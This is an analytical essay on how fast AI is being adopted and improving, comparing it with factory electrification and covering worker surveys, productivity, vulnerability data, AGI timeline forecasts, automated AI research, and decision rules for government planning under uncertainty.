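The electrification of factories is the classic example of slow adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used it to argue that economists could learn about computers from the history of electric power. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network's summary of the paper, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

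*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Their share had passed 50% by 1919 and reached about 78% in 1929.

Early electric motors brought little gain because factory owners changed nothing else. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, and in some textile mills a single motor drove over a thousand looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey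 factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying manufacturing to old steam-powered factories that were still too useful to replace. When manufacturers did rebuild, annual growth in manufacturing productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) rose from less than 1% over about three decades to more than 5% from 1919 to 1929.

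Electricity was only one cause of the surge. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour much more expensive, which gave employers another reason to reorganise, and conditions for investment were good. Even a planner who knew in 1900 exactly how good motors would become would have struggled to predict when the surge would come.

### Facebook took eight and a half

Consumer software can spread much faster because nobody has to rebuild anything. Facebook launched in 2004 and reached a billion users eight and a half years later, in 2012. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and took less than half as long, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. This comparison slightly understates ChatGPT's lead, since Facebook's billion were monthly users and ChatGPT's were weekly. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*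 (2026) puts Facebook's time at only six years, which fits if the count starts in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These totals show that AI is easy to try and that many people come back, but they don't measure how much each person does with it. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

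### How much work AI assists

Better evidence comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, describe its first round, in August 2024, as the first nationally representative American survey of the subject. The figures below come from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

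| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

More than three in five adults use AI, but it assists only about one working hour in 16. Equitable Growth calls this adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. It looks as though many people are trying AI but few employers have reorganised around it.

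The last two rows of the table also give a rough estimate of how much time AI saves when people use it. If all the savings came from assisted work, that work took 6.3% of hours but would have taken 8.5% without AI, a saving of about 26%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 28%. Models improved greatly in between, but workers don't report saving a larger share of the time their assisted work would otherwise take.

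Adoption also varies a lot between jobs in the same hospital. In the survey, 85.4% of information security analysts use AI, one of the highest rates, compared with 10.4% of licensed practical nurses. Among medical secretaries the rate is 16.8%, though a common method of predicting use from job content gives 61%. Equitable Growth also finds that use falls short of predictions in other jobs that involve sensitive records or where mistakes have serious consequences.

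### Forecasting the share of hours

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist 18% of American working hours by 2030 and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The median member of the public expected 10%.

The electricity case offers a way to check these forecasts. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the simplest such curve the odds of use (users to non-users) double at regular intervals:

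odds after t years = starting odds × 2^(t/d)

In American factories, the odds rose from about 0.05 in 1900 to 3.5 in 1929, doubling every 4.8 years. For working hours assisted by AI, the odds rose from 0.043 to 0.067 in seven quarters, a rate that would double them every 2.7 years.

| Pace from mid-2026 | Doubling time of the odds | Hours assisted at the end of 2030 | Half of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
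| Electricity in factories, 1900–1929 | 4.8 years | 11% | About 2045 |
| AI at work, 2024–2026 | 2.7 years | 18% | Late 2036 |

The experts' median forecast almost exactly matches the recent pace of AI, and the public's is close to the pace of electricity. This is partly a coincidence, because LEAP showed its panel a starting figure of 2%, which later research roughly doubled. Some experts might have given higher forecasts if they had seen the revised figure.

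The recent pace is also uncertain. TechInformed cites a figure of 5.2% of working hours for January and February 2026. If that is the same measure, half of the rise since 2024 came in about three months, which could be a real acceleration or noise in the survey. An assisted hour is also a much weaker sign of change than a machine with its own motor, because AI could assist half of all hours without employers having changed their methods much.

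### Productivity and missing jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, whereas it should be unusually high if AI were already transforming work.

This rules out a large surge so far, but a modest effect could easily be there. If the workers' estimates are right and they turned every saved hour into extra output, the rise in time saved from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours would have added about 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth (0.984/0.978 ≈ 1.006 over seven quarters). Ordinary swings in productivity are larger than that. Some workers presumably also spend saved time on breaks, which would make the effect smaller.

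Total economic growth is an even worse guide, because building data centres adds to it whether or not anybody uses them well.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the two organizations name AI as a possible cause.

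The study shows that white-collar hiring has changed, but not that AI caused the change, since the 1.5 million figure assumes the old trend would have continued, and other things changed after the pandemic too. The timing also counts against AI as the main explanation. ChatGPT was only five months old in April 2023, and well over a year later AI still assisted only about 4% of working hours. AI could explain more of the recent part of the gap, or employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Checking whether hiring has fallen most in the occupations where workers actually use AI would help test whether AI is the cause.

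### The developers who were slower with AI

People still cite an early 2025 METR experiment when they argue about whether AI saves time. METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do a total of 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

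The result is obsolete as evidence about today's tools. METR began a new round in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR didn't trust these figures either, and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were the most likely to be missing. Their reluctance to work without AI is also evidence of adoption among programmers.

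Later evidence mostly doesn't measure how much time AI saves ordinary programmers outside AI companies. OpenAI's success rates for its own research agents, for instance, show what agents can do alone at a company that builds them. The old trial is still useful because it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. They can therefore also be wrong about the 2.2% of hours they think it saves, and may now be overestimating or underestimating the savings.

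### Criminals can skip some of the steps

Malicious use could follow access much more quickly than legitimate use does. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy its lawyers, protect patients' records and train its staff. A ransomware gang can ignore legal and privacy rules. It also doesn't need a reliable product, because a failed attack usually does it little harm and it can try somewhere else.

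But someone with access must also want to cause harm, have whatever skill the AI doesn't supply, and be able to pay for the attack. Many of the worst attacks also need physical materials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people gain access to a model that could help make a chemical weapon. If one in 100 of them wants to make one, one in ten of those has the remaining skill and money, and one in ten of those can get the ingredients, then one person could make the weapon. If a better model made skill and money irrelevant, ten people could, and only the difficulty of getting ingredients would stop the other 90 who want to.

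Hacking needs no physical ingredients, so one of the main obstacles to misuse is absent. The remaining obstacles are mostly habit and lack of motive. Researchers told Axios, for example, that attackers have little incentive to change tactics. Predictions of misuse can fail for reasons like these even when the technology works. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections soon, and that this hadn't happened.

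### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

Data on software vulnerabilities offer a test of how quickly access turns into use. Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

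It would be easy to read the steady share as good news, since AI found a huge number of new flaws and attackers ignored almost all of them. But the number exploited is the number recorded multiplied by the share:

- 2025: fewer than 50,000 × 1.4% = fewer than 700
- 2026, to mid-November: more than 100,000 × 1.4% = more than 1,400

The number of exploited flaws roughly doubled. If attackers had been able to exploit only as many as in 2025, the share of flaws exploited would have dropped to about 0.7%.

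For the hospital, the number of flaws in its software matters more than the share of all recorded flaws that attackers use. If its software contains 50 recorded flaws, and each independently has a 1.4% chance of being used by attackers, the chance that they use at least one is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. With 100 flaws, it is 76%. Attackers might use the flaw against somebody else, though, and a hospital that installs updates promptly will have fixed many of its flaws.

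These figures still don't prove that AI has made attackers more active. The flaws in the 2026 total existed before anyone recorded them, and some might otherwise have stayed hidden until a criminal found them. The share doesn't measure whether attackers used AI or how many victims they had. It may rise later, because attackers have had only weeks to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Smaller suppliers may not keep up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that had been reported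 to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% were fixed. Some fixes may not be in the ledger yet, but even if the true number were several times higher, most of the flaws would still be open.

### Could AI remove its own barriers?

All these base rates come from technologies, such as electric motors, that couldn't help with their own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI could study how an office works, write the connecting software and train the staff, so some people who expect fast change think the history of electricity is a poor guide.

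The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, rather than cautious institutions, will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt anything. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important users. It argues that few rules slow AI companies down, and that once they had superintelligence, they could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. The group concedes that factories and robots present more barriers, but it doesn't think these are insurmountable.

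Kapoor and Narayanan reply that much of the delay has little to do with a lack of intelligence. Regulators want evidence from real use before they approve a medical device, and firms worry about being sued. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, largely because safety limited how fast companies could expand their road tests.

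Both sides can be right about different steps, but the slower view fits whole organisations better because the steps AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. Suppose a hospital needs three years to adopt a system, with two years for technical work and retraining and one for approvals and safety trials. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls from 36 months to 14.4, so adoption is only 2.5 times as fast overall. Even infinitely capable AI couldn't get the total below a year without changing the approval process as well.

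The survey of American workers supports the fast view for people who can decide for themselves whether to use AI. Special education teachers, who have some freedom in how they plan their work, use AI at a rate of 70.9%, about double the predicted rate. People who have used AI for at least six months also use it for more of their tasks, so adoption should deepen with experience. The low rate among medical secretaries supports the slower view, and better models alone may not change it much, because the privacy rules will be the same.

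Over the next few years, individuals working on computers will probably adopt AI quickly and regulated organisations more slowly. Adoption will probably be slowest where it requires installing or replacing equipment. Most attackers are in the first group. A hospital's security analysts are too, and they might use AI to find every weak point in the network within a week. But if one of those is a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software, the hospital still has to find the money for a new one and wait for delivery.

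## Why do informed people disagree about the pace?

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreements about AGI to three questions: whether present methods are enough to build it, how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research on AI, and whether organisations will adopt AI quickly. Two people can agree on one of these and still make forecasts decades apart because they disagree on the others.

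### Dates from 2027 to 2065

In its spring 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To count, the AI must do this on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

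These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

Members of the AI Futures Project expect strong AGI much sooner. After their 2026 revisions, Kokotajlo's median is about 2029 and Lifland's is about 2034.

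| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | About 2029 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's narrower criteria | 2033 |
| Lifland | Strong AGI | About 2034 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
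| LEAP superforecasters | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050 (middle half 2039 to 2065) |

Some of the 16 to 21 years between Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts and that of LEAP's median expert comes from differences in the questions they answered. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that no government slows AI down, and a system might exist for some time before most of a panel agreed that it did. Those differences could explain a few years, but hardly the whole gap.

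Amodei's date is the earliest, and Anthropic benefits if investors believe it. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI also tend to make the boldest predictions, so their spending isn't independent evidence for those predictions. Yet some leaders draw conclusions that don't obviously help their companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

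### Are present methods enough?

Scaling laws have held while computing power and training data grew by several orders of magnitude. People who think present methods are enough see no reason for the laws to fail at any particular size. Amodei and the AI Futures Project both hold roughly this view. They also expect researchers to keep finding smaller improvements, increasingly with AI's help.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic. He argues that systems trained to predict the next word lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. He proposes systems that instead learn abstract representations by observing the world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more sceptical and doubts that the whole approach of training large neural networks can succeed. The Decoder reports that a growing number of researchers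 consider language models a dead end.

AGI could be fairly close even if it needs a new method. In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. A decade from then is 2034, about Lifland's median. The dates in the 2050s and later come from people who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits.

Some critics add that present models can't invent the missing method either. If they are right, people will have to make the breakthrough, and automating the rest of AI research won't make it happen much sooner. In 2026, models solved mathematical problems with approaches that specialists had missed, which is evidence against the critics' view. But that success may not carry over to AI research, because mathematicians can check a finished proof, while a training method that looks promising in small experiments can still fail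 at full size.

Training data may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers already train on text written by models and on problems with checkable answers, which helps most in mathematics and programming. Nobody knows how well this works for skills without checkable answers.

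Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the important question is whether the models also improve at kinds of problems they weren't trained on. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for present methods, but weaker evidence if developers prepared their models for that type of puzzle.

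The two sides may also mean different things by "present methods". Reasoning models start as ordinary language models, but companies then train them in a new way. Someone who counts this training as a new method can fairly say that a new method was needed and that it already exists.

### How fast would capable AI change the economy?

People who expect fast change point to how readily workers have taken up AI. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. They also expect competition between companies and between states to speed adoption, and AI itself to help remove the barriers to it.

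Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI use is limited where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 cases in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance. In most of these cases, the organisations still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because it's harder to anticipate how a more complex model will behave.

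In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They place this position between two views they reject, one that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and another that treats today's institutions as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them.

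Medicine is their main example. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years. Unlike most sceptics, they also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation. Their position is therefore partly a plan for removing the bottlenecks, and if it worked, the economic effects would come sooner.

It's also compatible with early dates for AGI. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's date of 2029 and still expect most hospitals to work much as before in 2035. Sarma and colleagues call people who hold both views "economic skeptics", and say this group expects economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

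Productivity figures won't settle this disagreement soon. Firms that reorganise around a new technology pay for retraining and new systems before they see the benefits, so productivity can stall before it rises, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. Weak productivity growth today is therefore consistent with both slow change and fast change whose benefits haven't appeared yet. A sustained surge would be much more informative, because people who expect slow change don't predict one in the next few years.

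### When AI does AI research

The most dramatic forecasts depend on the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project predicted that this loop would begin within two to ten years and eventually produce systems far more capable than people.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on two numbers. Suppose that each doubling of AI's capability makes research f times as fast, but that the next doubling takes g times as much work because researchers have already found the easy improvements. Then

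time for next doubling = time for last doubling × g/f

If f is 1.5, g is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before it: 9.6 months, then 7.7, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months in total. Nothing can double infinitely often, so the formula must fail before then, but it shows how progress could go from ordinary to extremely fast in under five years.

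If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, so progress slows even as AI does more of the research. Nobody has good measurements of f and g for AI research as a whole, so both outcomes remain possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict a gradual increase in automation rather than a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that growth would be continuous, but thinks it would be very steep, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest.

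Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high g because research fields can get stuck. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers have relied on the same basic design, the Transformer, for most of a decade. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow AI research, but points out that progress has been fast anyway.

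### The work that AI can't speed up

Even a very fast AI researcher would have to wait for some things. Training runs take weeks, experiments compete for a limited number of chips, and someone has to choose which ideas deserve them. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 80% of research work becomes ten times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of what it was, so research becomes about 3.6 times as fast. The unchanged 20% limits the gain, just as the approvals that still took a year did at the hospital.

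| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times as fast | If that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder shows how much depends on the last few per cent. He estimates that AI already makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from mid-2026, that is spring 2028.

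The starting point matters less than one might expect. If AI now makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the same calculation gives 33 months, or spring 2029. But programmers can't become 20 times as fast unless AI speeds up at least 95% of their work. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, they can become at most ten times as fast, so the trend must flatten before it reaches 20, however steep it is today.

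People who expect rapid progress reply that the share isn't fixed. AI may learn to do the work that now holds research up, and researchers can change their methods, for example by testing more ideas on small models when chips are scarce. In a concession to the other side, one such group, the AI Futures Project, recently added to its model the time needed to retrain an AI with each new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

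A bottleneck can also limit the loop without making progress slow. In the example where each doubling took 0.8 times as long as the last, if a fifth of the research can't be sped up, research never becomes more than five times as fast. The doubling time still falls from 12 months to about five. It then lengthens as the remaining improvements get harder to find, returning to 12 months about six years after the start. Progress would be faster than anything most governments have planned for, though it wouldn't be an explosion.

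### What the companies report

The success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

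Doubling an AI agent's success rate can more than quadruple the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task themselves if the agent fails. At 23% success, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, a saving of about 6%. At 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, a saving of about 29%. If checking took an hour and a half instead, delegation would lose time even at 46%.

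OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

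Researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgement, and some complained of "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

The test of agents on two unpublished papers also points to judgement as the main bottleneck. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' first ideas were close to those of the human authors. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that human graders later found, and they never recommended accepting the agents' papers in dozens of rounds of review. The agents had a good idea of what was wrong but couldn't fix it.

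Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the estimate relies partly on the model's assessment of its own work.

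More automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may need it just to maintain the present pace as improvements get harder to find. METR therefore also looked at results. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

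These figures are consistent only if Claude also speeds up work that people lead. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude presumably helps with much of the other 74%, but METR may also have given AI too much credit. It didn't run a controlled experiment, and the company's computing power and staff changed over the same period.

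In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning that *effective compute* would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, so it grows fourfold if computing power doubles and algorithms need half as much of it.

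| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The groups nearly agree on the second assumption. Such a result would multiply the superforecasters' odds of a threefold acceleration by about 2.5 and leave the experts' odds almost unchanged. Both groups would still think it unlikely, which suggests that they expect serious bottlenecks even if AI is the better researcher.

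The deadline also lowered the probabilities participants gave. The two years had to end before 2029, so a model that first beat people at month-long projects in late 2027 would have come too late to cause most of the acceleration. A participant could therefore give a low probability and still expect progress to speed up threefold in the 2030s.

The groups disagreed far more about how much AI would change the world than about how fast it would improve. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Many experts thought such an acceleration implied AGI and therefore huge changes in the physical world, while superforecasters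 expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent those changes.

There were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed these medians a lot. The convergence on month-long projects is still useful because it gives both groups a result to watch for.

### What should change people's minds

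The evidence so far counts most against the view that present methods can't produce new ideas, and little against the view that the economy will change slowly. AI is doing much more of the research work, and progress at one leading company has probably sped up, but there is no sign yet that the bottlenecks in research have gone.

| Observation | Who should revise their view | Situation in December 2026 |
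|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem without human help | People who think present methods can't produce new ideas | Has happened, in mathematics |
| Models do well on puzzles whose rules they must work out for themselves | People who expect AGI to need a new method | Has largely happened: 79% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup |
| A much larger training run brings little improvement on new kinds of problem | People who think present methods are enough | No public evidence of this |
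| Output per hour grows unusually fast for several years | People who expect slow economic change | Hasn't happened |
| The share of working hours that AI assists stops rising | People who expect fast economic change | Hasn't happened: the American share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in under two years |
| Specialists accept an AI's paper on the open question they had been studying themselves | People who think AI lacks research judgement | Didn't happen in the test on two papers; the newest models haven't taken it |
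| AI beats people at open-ended, month-long research projects | Superforecasters who doubt a threefold acceleration | Hasn't happened: the best measured time horizon is about a working week, at 50% success |
| AI does more than half of the research at a leading company | People with long timelines | Not known to have happened: Anthropic's figure was 26% in August |
| AI does most of the research, but progress doesn't speed up | People who expect the feedback loop to take off | Too early to judge |
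| Progress is three times as fast for two years | People who expect lasting bottlenecks | Hasn't happened: METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice as fast, over one year |

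## How should governments plan when the pace is unknown?

Governments will have to make many decisions before most of those observations are available. Some of these decisions depend heavily on how fast AI improves, while others would be the same under almost any forecast. A simple calculation helps to tell them apart.

### Prepare or wait?

Suppose a government can either prepare for fast AI progress or wait. Preparing costs, say, $10 billion either way. Waiting costs $100 billion if progress is fast, because dangerous systems arrive before the safeguards do, and nothing if progress is slow.

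The most common rule is to choose the option with the lowest *expected loss*, the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of fast progress is p, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, while preparing always has a loss of 10. Preparing therefore has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 10%.

Officials who can't agree on p could instead choose the option with the *least worst-case regret*. Regret is the difference between the loss they suffer and the smallest loss they could have suffered in the same future. The table shows what happens if preparation costs 10 and if it costs 60.

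| Option | Regret if progress is fast | Regret if progress is slow | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, at a cost of 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, when preparing costs 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Prepare, at a cost of 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait, when preparing costs 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If preparation costs 10, the expected-loss and regret rules both favour preparing unless fast progress is very unlikely. If it costs 60, preparing has the lower expected loss only if the chance of fast progress exceeds 60%, and the regret rule favours waiting.

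More generally, if preparing costs c and prevents damage of L, it reduces the expected loss when p is greater than c/L. The regret rule favours preparing when c is less than L − c, or less than half of L. The expected-loss rule gives the same result when p is 50%, so in this example using the regret rule amounts to assuming that fast and slow progress are equally likely, even though the rule doesn't require a probability. Someone who is confident that the chance of fast progress is 10% or 90% has no good reason to use it.

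*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a third rule, *maximin*, which ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. Here it would favour preparing even at a cost of 99, because waiting could cost 100. The statistician Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed the regret rule in 1951. Dominitz and Manski don't think any of these rules is best in general. But nearly all researchers agree on rejecting a *dominated* option, one that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse.

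The regret rule's result also depends on which futures are on the list. If we add a future in which waiting costs 1,000, the worst regret from waiting rises to 940, and the rule now favours preparing at a cost of 60, however unlikely the new future is. Dominitz and Manski say the list should be realistic, without assuming away uncertainty or ignoring credible evidence. But people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which futures are realistic.

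Planners can combine the two rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of the models that economists use. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model, then looks for the policy whose worst-case regret across the models is smallest. A government could use probabilities to average over the outcomes within each camp's view of AI progress, then choose the policy whose worst-case regret across those views is smallest.

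### Which disagreements matter?

Even wide disagreement among forecasters may not change the decision. In the 2025 pilot survey, the median probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If a tripling would cause damage of 100 that preparation could prevent, both groups should support a measure that costs less than 8 and reject one that costs more than 20. Their disagreement matters only for measures that cost between those amounts.

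Real preparations rarely prevent all of the damage, and some are useful even if progress is slow. If a measure prevents a share r of the damage and brings other benefits worth b in every future, it pays when

p > (c − b) / (r × L)

Suppose the measure costs 10 but prevents only half of the damage. The threshold then rises from 10% to 20%, so the superforecasters should oppose it and the experts should be indifferent. If it also brings benefits worth 8 whatever happens, the threshold falls to 4% and both groups should support it. If those other benefits are worth more than the cost, acting is better than waiting whatever the forecast.

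### Is under-preparing always the worse error?

People often argue that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, evaluations and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

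However, money spent on speculative scenarios isn't available for present problems. Big companies can bear compliance costs more easily than start-ups can, and badly designed rules could keep defenders from using AI tools that protect them. Such harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that, taken to extremes, the argument for precaution can justify almost any measure, because supporters can always point to a possible catastrophe.

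In the worked example, where preparation costs 60 and the damage is 100, preparation is worthwhile only if fast progress is more than 60% likely. If the damage is 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.6%. So anyone can defend any measure by imagining a bad enough disaster. The best reply is to ask how much of the disaster the measure would prevent. If it would prevent only 1%, the threshold goes back up to 60%. If a rule would do more harm than good in a fast-moving world, for example by taking AI tools away from defenders, a higher chance of fast progress weakens the case for it.

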